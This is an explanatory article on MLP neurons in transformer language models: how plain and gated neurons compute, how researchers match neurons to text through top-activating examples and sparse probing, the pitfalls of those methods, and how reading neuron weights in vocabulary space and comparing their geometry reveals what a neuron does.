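# Neurons in the MLP layers of language models: what they respond to, what they do, and how they compare between models

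## What is an MLP neuron, and what does it compute?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, which is often called a feed-forward network, or FFN. An MLP neuron is one unit in an MLP layer. It computes a single number, its activation, from the model's internal state at one point in the text, then changes that state in proportion to the activation. Researchers refer to a neuron by its layer and its index within the layer.

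Researchers study neurons partly because they are easy to access. Anyone who has a model's weights can record a neuron's activation on any text, read the numbers that define it, switch it off, or set it to a chosen value and see what the model writes. In image networks, this kind of work found neurons with recognisable roles, such as responding to curves. Researchers have long disagreed about whether neurons in language models have roles nearly as clear, and readers need to know fairly exactly what a neuron computes to follow that dispute.

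### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the average English token is 3.94 characters long. The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version). Each layer then adds something to that vector.

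The running total is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a plain sum:

stream after a block = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each token position has its own stream. After the last block, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score for coming next. This description of a transformer, as a shared stream that components read from and add to, comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

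Attention layers move information between positions, so the residual stream at a pronoun can pick up information about a noun ten tokens earlier. An MLP layer applies the same weights to each position separately, and its only input at a position is the residual stream there. If a neuron responds to something further back in the text, an attention layer must already have moved that information to the current position.

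### The plain neuron

In the original transformer each neuron has two weight vectors, both as long as the stream. The input weights, w_in, determine what the neuron responds to, and the output weights, w_out, determine what it adds. With x for the stream:

activation = f(w_in · x)

contribution to the stream = activation × w_out

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The function f is a nonlinearity. In the original design it is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of the MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant in some models.

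In a toy example, the stream is (1, 2, 0) and a neuron's input weights are (0.5, 1, −1). The dot product is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 + (−1) × 0 = 2.5. Because this is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the activation is 2.5. If the output weights are (0, 0.4, −0.2), the neuron adds 2.5 times that vector, which is (0, 1.0, −0.5), and the stream becomes (1, 3, −0.5). If the stream were (1, −2, 0) instead, the dot product would be −1.5, ReLU would set the activation to zero, and the neuron would add nothing.

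The dot product is large when the stream points in roughly the same direction as the input weights. A ReLU neuron therefore detects one direction in the stream and, when it is present, adds a vector along another direction, which can vary in size but never reverses.

Two details complicate the picture for real models. Before the MLP layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size; the worked examples here leave that out. And many models replace ReLU with a smoother curve. GPT-2 used GELU. The one that matters most for current models is SiLU, also known as Swish:

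SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is nearly z for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z. In between, it dips below zero to about −0.28, which matters for some gated neurons.

### The gated neuron

Most current models use a different kind of neuron, with two readings of the stream instead of one. The idea of gating is older, but Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several forms of it in the MLP layers of a transformer. In the form that caught on, SwiGLU, the neuron has an extra vector of gate weights, w_gate:

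activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

The neuron's contribution is still its activation times w_out. Since each neuron now has three weight vectors rather than two, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the model's size and computation the same. The model's error on held-out text, measured as log-perplexity, fell from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU. Shazeer had no theory to explain this modest gain and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have since adopted SwiGLU, and still describes the reasons for its success as poorly understood. Google's Gemma models use a similar design with GELU in place of SiLU.

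The important change for interpreting neurons is that the sign of a gated neuron's activation can vary with the text, so the same neuron can push the stream either way along its output direction. Suppose the gate reading is 2 and the linear reading (w_in · x) is −1. SiLU(2) is 2 × 0.88, or about 1.76, so the activation is about −1.76. With the same output weights as before, (0, 0.4, −0.2), the neuron adds (0, −0.70, 0.35) to the stream. If the linear reading is +1 instead, the neuron adds the opposite, (0, 0.70, −0.35). If one of these pushes makes a word more likely, the other makes it less likely.

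These two sides are the neuron's positive and negative poles. The text that makes a neuron's activation strongly positive may have little to do with the text that makes it strongly negative, so a description based only on the highest activations can miss what the neuron does at its negative pole.

Even two poles are a simplification, because two readings with two signs each make four cases:

| Gate reading | Linear reading | Activation | Pole |
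|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | positive |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | negative |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | negative |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | positive |

The activations in the last two rows come from the dip in SiLU. They are usually small, but they can still be informative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) give an example in *GLUScope*, a tool that sorts a neuron's text examples by these four cases. In OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, the output weights of neuron 9634 in the final layer correspond closely to the word "again". They could see no pattern in the text when both readings were positive. The pattern was clear when both were negative, where "again" was often the right next word, as it is after "once". Those activations were much smaller than the neuron's largest ones, so a list of its top examples would have left them out.

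Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change a gated neuron's output, because the activation also changes sign and cancels the change in w_out. Whether a given input makes the activation positive or negative is therefore an accident of training. This is harmless within one model, but the same neuron could appear in two models with opposite signs.

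### Why neurons, rather than some other set of numbers?

The residual stream is also a list of numbers, and a shorter one. Why not ask what its 700th entry means?

Nothing in the architecture makes the 700th entry special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If we apply a random invertible transformation to all the vectors, and the inverse transformation to the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, but every entry now holds a different mixture of the old ones. There is therefore no reason to expect any individual entry to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues say the same is true of the residual stream.

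Rotating the hidden layer of an MLP changes what the network computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have readings 1 and −1, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). A gated layer has the same property, since it applies SiLU to each neuron's gate reading separately and multiplies the result by that neuron's linear reading.

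Interpretability researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis, and many use the word "neuron" only for coordinates in one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, goes further and says the word has no meaning elsewhere. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron means. It also makes meaningful quantities somewhat more likely to line up with neurons, but as Elhage and colleagues stress, this is not guaranteed.

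There is some evidence that the choice of coordinates matters in practice. Arora and colleagues studied a simple task, making a verb agree with its subject, and looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could account for the model's choice of verb. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were entries of the MLP layer's output. The output is a weighted sum of those activations, so the two contain much the same information in different coordinates. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference, which seems plausible.

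The other thing to know about neurons is how many there are. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, 458,752 in all. The figures for the family, with the totals worked out from the published layer sizes, are:

| Llama 3 model | Layers | Stream width | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 |
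| 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 |

In the smallest of these models, each neuron has three weight vectors of 4,096 numbers. Together, the neurons account for about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters. There are too many neurons to inspect them all by hand.

Some large models use mixture-of-experts layers, which contain many smaller MLPs called experts. The model sends each token through only a few experts, so most of the layer's neurons compute nothing at a given position. DeepSeek V3 has this design in most of its layers, according to *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast hardware can run language models. The neuron formulas still hold inside each expert, but tools for ordinary MLP layers do not always work on these models. GLUScope, for example, cannot handle them directly.

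### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things with no evident common meaning. The review's example is an image neuron that activates for both cats and cars. A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing. Whether a common meaning is evident can depend on the reader, since one person may see a connection between two kinds of text that another misses. Elhage and colleagues thought in 2022 that monosemantic neurons were rare in large language models. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in current large models do have one central concept. *I Can See Everything* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) presents his claim alongside other researchers' reactions.

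According to the superposition hypothesis, polysemantic neurons exist because a network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, though Elhage and colleagues concede that they have no fully satisfactory definition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were frequently present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

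Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if all five have length one, a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour and at −0.81 on the remaining two. ReLU removes the negative readings. The network must either filter out the positive readings or work despite them, which it can do as long as the features seldom occur together. These were very small networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much would generalise to real models.

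The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons, although the two are often treated as one phenomenon. If a layer has two neurons and two features that lie along the diagonals, both neurons respond to both features and so are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because there are no more features than neurons. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, for example in a word embedding, which has no neurons.

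A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train separately on recordings of the first one's activations. Its purpose is to find the features even if they do not line up with neurons. It takes a vector x from the model, for example the output of an MLP layer, and computes a much longer list of numbers:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix, b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets, and g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The SAE then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned vectors, its dictionary, with the entries of f as the weights. It is trained to rebuild x closely while keeping only a few entries of f nonzero at a time. The SAEs in Arora and colleagues' comparison had eight entries for every dimension of the vectors they rebuilt, or 32,768 per layer. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for one thing. The rebuilt vector is never exactly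 x, so they have to include the difference as an error term.

However the dispute over meaning is resolved, research on neurons comes down to two questions. The first is what a neuron does, meaning which text activates it and how its activation changes the output. The second is whether another model has the same neuron. A neuron's position in its layer doesn't help answer the second question. An MLP layer sums its neurons' contributions, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so shuffling all 14,336 neurons of a layer along with their weights would leave the model's computation unchanged. Neuron 512 in one model is therefore no more related to neuron 512 in a separately trained model than to any other neuron there, and researchers have to find its counterpart by comparing what the neurons do.

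## How do researchers match neurons with the text that activates them?

Researchers can start from either a neuron or a concept. To find what a neuron responds to, they run a large body of text through the model and look at the places where the neuron's activation is highest. This can turn up things nobody thought to look for. To find neurons that respond to a concept, such as the French language, they collect text with and without it and look for neurons whose activations distinguish the two. This method also gives a score for how well a neuron fits the concept.

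### From a neuron to its text

To find the text that activates a particular neuron, researchers record its activation at every token in a corpus and keep the tokens where it is highest, each with some surrounding text. Someone then reads these snippets, called the neuron's top-activating examples, and tries to work out what they have in common. In a model that predicts the next token, information only flows forwards, so the text after the high-activation token cannot have affected the neuron's activation there.

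Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, matched neurons with text in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They compared an MLP layer to a lookup table, in which each neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain text and its output weights are the value stored under that key. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 of the model's 65,536. For each neuron, they computed the activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

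The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the snippets fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow. For example, a neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common from layer 10 upwards. One neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, although the snippets had no particular word in common.

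Geva and colleagues checked this trend without annotators by removing single tokens from the top 50 examples for each of 1,600 neurons. Removing the last token changed the activation much more than removing the first, but this difference was smaller in the upper layers, which is consistent with upper neurons depending less on the exact last token.

They also published the complete annotation of one neuron, number 895 in layer 5. Of its 25 snippets, 21 end in the word "press", whether the text is about pressing a button, a press conference or a wrestling move. The annotator labelled four snippets as about news, three of which also end in "press". Three snippets fitted neither pattern, and two end in "switched". The neuron may also respond to "switched", but two examples were too few to count under the rule of three.

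The same search is practical on much larger models. A public dataset of top-activating examples for Llama 3 8B has 32 snippets for each of the model's neurons, more than 14 million snippets in all. Its makers ran 4 million segments of web text through the model, which took about 12 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Each segment was 128 tokens long, but to save memory they ranked segments only by the activation at the 96th token. The ranking therefore covered only about 4 million tokens for each neuron, and something that occurs once in ten million tokens would probably not appear. The snippets also include only 32 tokens before the high activation, so whatever caused it may lie outside the snippet.

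The trend reported for this dataset is similar to the one in the older model. Some neurons in the lower layers responded to a single word or part of a word. One in layer 15 responded to the idea of removing something to relieve a bad situation, and one in layer 24 to discussions of highly intelligent and successful people. These examples were hand-picked. Researchers now have language models write descriptions of the snippets, partly because nobody could read all 14 million.

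Llama 3 has gated neurons, so a list of the highest activations includes only the positive ones. GLUScope instead keeps a separate list for each of the four sign combinations. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts, stored 16 examples per list, and counted how often each combination occurred. An earlier version of the search, which kept only the highest and lowest activations, took about 25 hours on one workstation GPU.

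The separate lists for OLMo's "again" neuron also showed that when the gate reading was positive and the linear reading negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze had expected from the neuron's weights that its activation would be positive most of the time, but it was often negative.

### From a concept to its neurons

If researchers already have a concept in mind, they can use probing, which means training a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. An ordinary probe reads all the neurons in a layer, so it can succeed without revealing which of them matter. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, limited the classifier to k neurons at a time. This is sparse probing. The classifier computes

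probability that the feature is present = σ(b + c₁a₁ + … + c_k a_k)

where a₁ to a_k are the activations of the chosen neurons, b and the c's are learned numbers, and σ is the same function as in SiLU, whose output is always between 0 and 1.

To find neurons for French, they took transcripts of the European Parliament in nine languages and averaged each neuron's activation over each passage. A quick way to choose neurons is to score each one by a difference of averages:

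score of neuron j = average activation in French − average activation in the other languages

The researchers then train the classifier on the k neurons with the highest scores and test it on passages left out of training. The neurons with the highest individual scores may not form the best set, though, and trying every set soon becomes impractical. A layer of the largest model they studied has 16,384 neurons, which make about 134 million pairs. In their main method, they started with a classifier on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest coefficients, retrained, and repeated until k were left. For small k, they could also use a slower method guaranteed to find the best set.

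With k = 1, the classifier is a threshold on one neuron's activation. Its precision is the share of tokens above the threshold that have the feature, and its recall is the share of tokens with the feature that are above the threshold. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two and reaches 1 only if both are perfect. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to a broader feature than the labeled one. For example, one neuron found with a probe for passive verbs was active on all passive verbs, but also on prepositions next to them and on some other past participles. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron's feature is narrower than the labeled one.

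Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 features in seven models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the clearest results were for what they call context neurons, which are active through most of a certain kind of passage. In the 1-billion-parameter model, neuron 3108 in layer 6 is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other languages. They also found French neurons in models of different sizes. Setting a French neuron to zero raised prediction error on French text by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest. The largest model has over 40 times as many neurons, so it may depend less on any one of them.

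Even these neurons don't match their categories exactly. The French neuron is also active on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues thought that the context neurons were monosemantic but said this was extremely hard to prove, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" reports a search for neurons that were active on compound words such as "social security" but not on other word pairs that contained only one of the two words. Many neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they were also active on many unrelated sequences of tokens. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly all other text, because the three were seldom active together on anything else. A high score for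 a probe that uses one neuron (k = 1) therefore shows only that the neuron can separate the two sets of text in the experiment, which is weak evidence that it has one meaning.

As models grew, programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons, but parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some very simple features were easiest to predict in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model can split a feature between several neurons. Instead of one neuron for words in capitals, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. They also looked for a neuron that marked false statements and didn't find one. Their probes needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy, and they suspected that the probes were detecting unexpected endings rather than falsehood.

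For languages there is an even simpler method, which needs no classifier. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron's activation was above zero in text from each language. They then scaled these frequencies so that they added up to one, and computed the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is a language's share and the sum runs over all the languages. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal and falls to zero when one language has everything. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of French tokens and on 1% each of German and Spanish tokens. The shares are about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, and the entropy is 0.28 (with natural logarithms), whereas equal shares would give 1.10. A neuron that is active on 0.3% of French tokens and 0.01% of the others has exactly the same entropy, so a second rule is needed to exclude neurons that are hardly ever active.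 *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives the cut-offs: Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and counted a neuron as specific to a language only if its frequency there was above the 95th percentile of all the frequencies. A neuron can pass for two or more languages at once.

Entropy selection is still used, for example in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026). It works poorly for gated neurons because it depends only on whether an activation is above zero. A gated neuron could be positive half the time in both French and German but take much larger values in French, and its entropy would not reflect the difference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes measuring how much a neuron's full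 activation distributions overlap for each pair of languages.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Top-activating examples are a tiny and unusual sample of what a neuron responds to. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. The training data had over 100 million tokens, so the average neuron was probably active on at least 10 million of them, while the annotators read only 25 examples per neuron.

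*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of the problem. It studies BERT, an older Google model that turns whole sentences into vectors. Among questions from the website Quora, those that activated unit 221 most were about the meaning of song lyrics. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. A researcher who looked at only one of these datasets would have found a convincing explanation of the unit, but that explanation would have depended on which dataset they used.

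Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated this with 25 randomly chosen units and four corpora. Two annotators looked at each set of ten top sentences, mixed in with sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which was which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units, compared with 14% of the random sets. This suggests the patterns were mostly real, but they depended on the corpus, and each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the units. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT giving similar sentences similar vectors, so that the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another.

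These units, however, are entries of BERT's final output vector, not MLP neurons. That vector has no privileged basis, so it isn't very surprising that its entries were no more meaningful than random directions. Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison for MLP neurons, using the compound words, and found that single neurons predicted the feature better than random mixtures did.

An MLP neuron's top examples can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model activates on many different token sequences, including "prime factors". But when Gurnee and colleagues looked at its top 20 examples from 10 billion tokens of text, 16 were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have concluded that the neuron detects one German word stem.

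A made-up neuron with the same problem shows how little a theme like this can account for. Suppose that its activation is positive at about 102,000 positions in a corpus, and that researchers check how many of those positions fit the theme of the top examples:

| Activation | Positions | Average activation | Total activation | Share that fits the theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 8 | 40 | 9 | 360 | 100% |
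| 4 to 8 | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 0 to 4 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1% |

The top 20 snippets all come from the first row, so they all fit the theme. But snippets that fit the theme account for only 360 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,360 of the 110,360 units of activation, or about 2%. If the researchers instead drew 20 random snippets from each row, they would expect about 20, 2 and 0 to fit, and would see that their explanation fails below the first row.

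OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a 2024 set of tools for small models such as GPT-2, includes a viewer that, according to Gerstner and Schütze, shows examples from several ranges of a neuron's activation as well as from the top. For a gated neuron, researchers would have to sample across the range separately for each combination of signs.

It is less clear how much the weak activations matter. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation, so in the made-up example the contribution at each position in the top row is nine times as large as at an average position in the bottom row. The many small contributions may add up to something useful, or they may be noise that mostly doesn't affect the model's output, and researchers can't tell which by reading snippets.

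Sampling across the range also doesn't help if the corpus is too narrow. Bolukbasi and colleagues mainly recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. They tested individual words by dividing the sentences into five groups by activation and checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Within a single corpus, it did for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% kept the same trend in all four corpora. That is still far above chance for four corpora at once, so some of the units' associations with words were general, but most were not.

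Researchers can also check a neuron by averaging its activation separately for every token in the vocabulary, which takes little compute. Gurnee and colleagues consider this slightly more robust than reading top examples. Their probes had found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports. The averages showed that most of these neurons responded to words about the sport in general, and that the ice hockey neuron was better described as a Canada neuron.

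Neurons found by probing need the same scrutiny, because a probe's score depends on the text it is tested against. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, although titles made up less than half of its activations. Almost all the rest were on section headings. The comparison text was a random sample of other tokens, in which the neuron's other triggers were too rare to affect the score.

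## What do a neuron's weights show before any text is run?

Anything researchers learn from a neuron's activations depends partly on the text they run through the model, whereas the neuron's weights are the same for any text. But each weight vector is a list of thousands of numbers, which a person can't understand without translating it into another form.

### Vocabulary projection

The usual translation uses the model's own output matrix, U. It has one column per token, and the model scores a token by taking the dot product of the final stream with that token's column. Vocabulary projection puts a neuron's output weights in place of the stream:

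z = w_out U

The result has one number per token. A positive activation promotes the tokens with the highest numbers and suppresses those with the lowest. For the toy neuron with output weights (0, 0.4, −0.2) and a vocabulary of four tokens, the projection looks like this:

| Token | Column of U | Projection | Change in score at activation 2.5 | Change in score at activation −1.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
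| again | (0, 2, −1) | 1.0 | +2.5 | −1.76 |
| later | (1, 1, 0) | 0.4 | +1.0 | −0.70 |
| cat | (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| never | (0, −1, 1) | −0.6 | −1.5 | +1.06 |

The neuron promotes "again" at its positive pole and "never" at its negative pole. The last two columns omit the normalisation before the output matrix. Researchers project input weights in the same way to see which predictions in the residual stream a neuron responds to.

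The projection is more reliable in late layers, because the output matrix is applied only to the final stream, just after the last layer's neurons add their vectors. A vector added in layer 2 of 32 also stays in the sum, but thirty more layers process it, and what they add in response may affect the scores more than the vector does directly. The early stream also still largely represents the current token rather than a guess about the next one, so the model's input embeddings can work better for interpreting neurons there. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that is active on "Ireland". Only its gate weights clearly relate to Ireland when projected with the output matrix, but "Ireland" is among the top tokens for all three of its weight vectors when the input embeddings are used instead.

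Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, measured how far each neuron's projection concentrates on a few tokens. Their measure is kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((z − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and large when a few tokens lie far from all the others. In OLMo 2 7B, the typical kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, mostly in the middle and final layers. Other model families had a similar profile. A neuron with low kurtosis can still be important, since some neurons adjust the model's confidence without favouring particular tokens.

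### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

A neuron's weight vectors can also be compared with one another, without a dictionary. Gerstner and Schütze did this using cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A plain neuron adds more of whatever it detects if the cosine between its input and output weights is near 1, and removes some of it if the cosine is near −1.

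Gated neurons read two directions, so there are more cases. Flipping the signs of w_in and w_out together leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged, but it reverses the sign of cos(w_gate, w_out). Only the size of that cosine is therefore informative. The sign of cos(w_in, w_out) survives the flip and does matter. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two cosines define six classes. The last column gives each class's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B, worked out from the published counts:

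| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

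In an enrichment neuron, all three vectors lie roughly along one line, and the neuron writes more of what it detected. Suppose the stream contains 2 units of a direction that stands for "review". All three vectors point along that direction, and the two reading vectors have length 1 while the output vector has length 0.2. The gate and linear readings are both 2, and the activation is 1.76 × 2 = 3.52. The neuron adds 0.2 × 3.52 = 0.70 units, so the stream now has 2.70 units of "review".

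A depletion neuron removes part of what it detected. With the same readings and the output vector reversed, it would leave 1.30 units of "review". Because SiLU dips below zero for negative inputs, enrichment and depletion neurons both have a weak opposite effect when the gate reading is slightly negative. At −1 unit of "review", the enrichment neuron's activation is 0.27, which moves the stream a little closer to zero, to −0.95.

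The gate of a conditional neuron detects something other than what the neuron changes, for example whether a verb is likely to come next. If a verb is likely, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens whatever the residual stream contains along the neuron's linear input direction, whether that is evidence for or against "review", and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and output weights lie along the same line, and the linear input weights detect something else. Such a neuron might detect "review" with its gate, then add more of it if a verb is likely and subtract some if not. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither its gate nor its linear input detects. One in OLMo-7B detects words such as "here" and "therein" and promotes "there", and its strongest activation was on the phrase "here or".

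Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, which took less than a minute per model. In all 12, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11, and over 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. The late layers had fewer neurons that wrote along a direction they read, and those were often depletion or proportional change neurons. The claim that enrichment dominates therefore applies to conditional enrichment, and only among neurons outside the large orthogonal class.

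Some models depart from this profile. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer were conditional enrichment neurons. The next layers had almost none, and their share rose again around layers 11 to 17. Conditional depletion neurons peaked at 17% of a layer in the middle of OLMo-1B and were nearly absent from some other models. Earlier work on GPT-2, which has ungated neurons, found the depletion-like neurons mostly in the early layers. The profile may therefore be specific to gated models, although GPT-2 also differs from the 12 models in other ways.

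Gerstner and Schütze (2025) suggest that the depth profile arises because the classes do different jobs at different stages. When a model recalls a fact, it adds related concepts to its representation of the subject early on, and enrichment neurons seem suited to this. Their output weights are rarely an exact copy of their input weights, so a neuron that detects "Ireland" could write something closer to "Dublin". Depletion neurons could then remove properties that the next token doesn't require. This explanation fits the depth profile, but they also based it on that profile, and they left testing it by switching off each class of neurons to future work.

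They also have an explanation for why the conditional classes are so much larger than the unconditional ones. Two vectors can be at right angles to each other and still both resemble a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron can therefore use two reading vectors at right angles to check twice for a single concept. If both reading vectors were (1, 0), the activation would be strongly positive over half of the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is strongly positive in only one quarter, which makes the neuron more selective.

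Double checking also means that the geometric classes don't correspond exactly to meanings. A conditional depletion neuron in OLMo-7B checks in two ways that "these" is absent from the stream while words like "nowadays" are present. It then promotes "these", presumably for the phrase "these days". Geometrically, the neuron removes a signal against "these", but a reader would more naturally say that it predicts the word.

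### Untangling one neuron's weights

Projecting a weight vector onto the vocabulary gives one ranked list of tokens. If the neuron represents several concepts, the list mixes them, and the strongest can hide the rest. Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate them with an algorithm called ROTATE, which uses only the weights. It relies on the hypothesis that when a direction has one meaning, its projection onto the vocabulary has high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens score far from the rest. To support this, they compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. But the concept neurons were already known for coherent vocabulary projections, so the comparison is partly circular.

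For one weight vector w, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a random vector h and reflect w with it: v = w − 2(w · h)h / (h · h). This changes the direction of w but not its length.
2. Project v onto the vocabulary and compute a loss: −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(v, w).
3. Adjust h by gradient descent to lower the loss, for up to 3,000 steps. The final v is called a vocabulary channel.
4. Hide the tokens that stand out most in this channel, so that the next round can't find them again.
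5. Start again with a new h, until there are 50 channels.

The first term of the loss rewards a projection with a few extreme tokens, the second keeps the channel close to the original vector, and λ sets the balance between them. Step 4 was essential because without it nearly every round found the same channel.

In neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, one gate channel and one linear input channel both consist of forms of "until". On the phrase "it wasn't until 1817", the gate reading was positive and the linear reading negative, which gave an activation of −4.53. When the activation is negative, the output channels promote "wasn't", "didn't", "wait" and words for "until" in several languages. Positive activations occur on technical text about negation and signs, and promote words such as "negative" and "positive".

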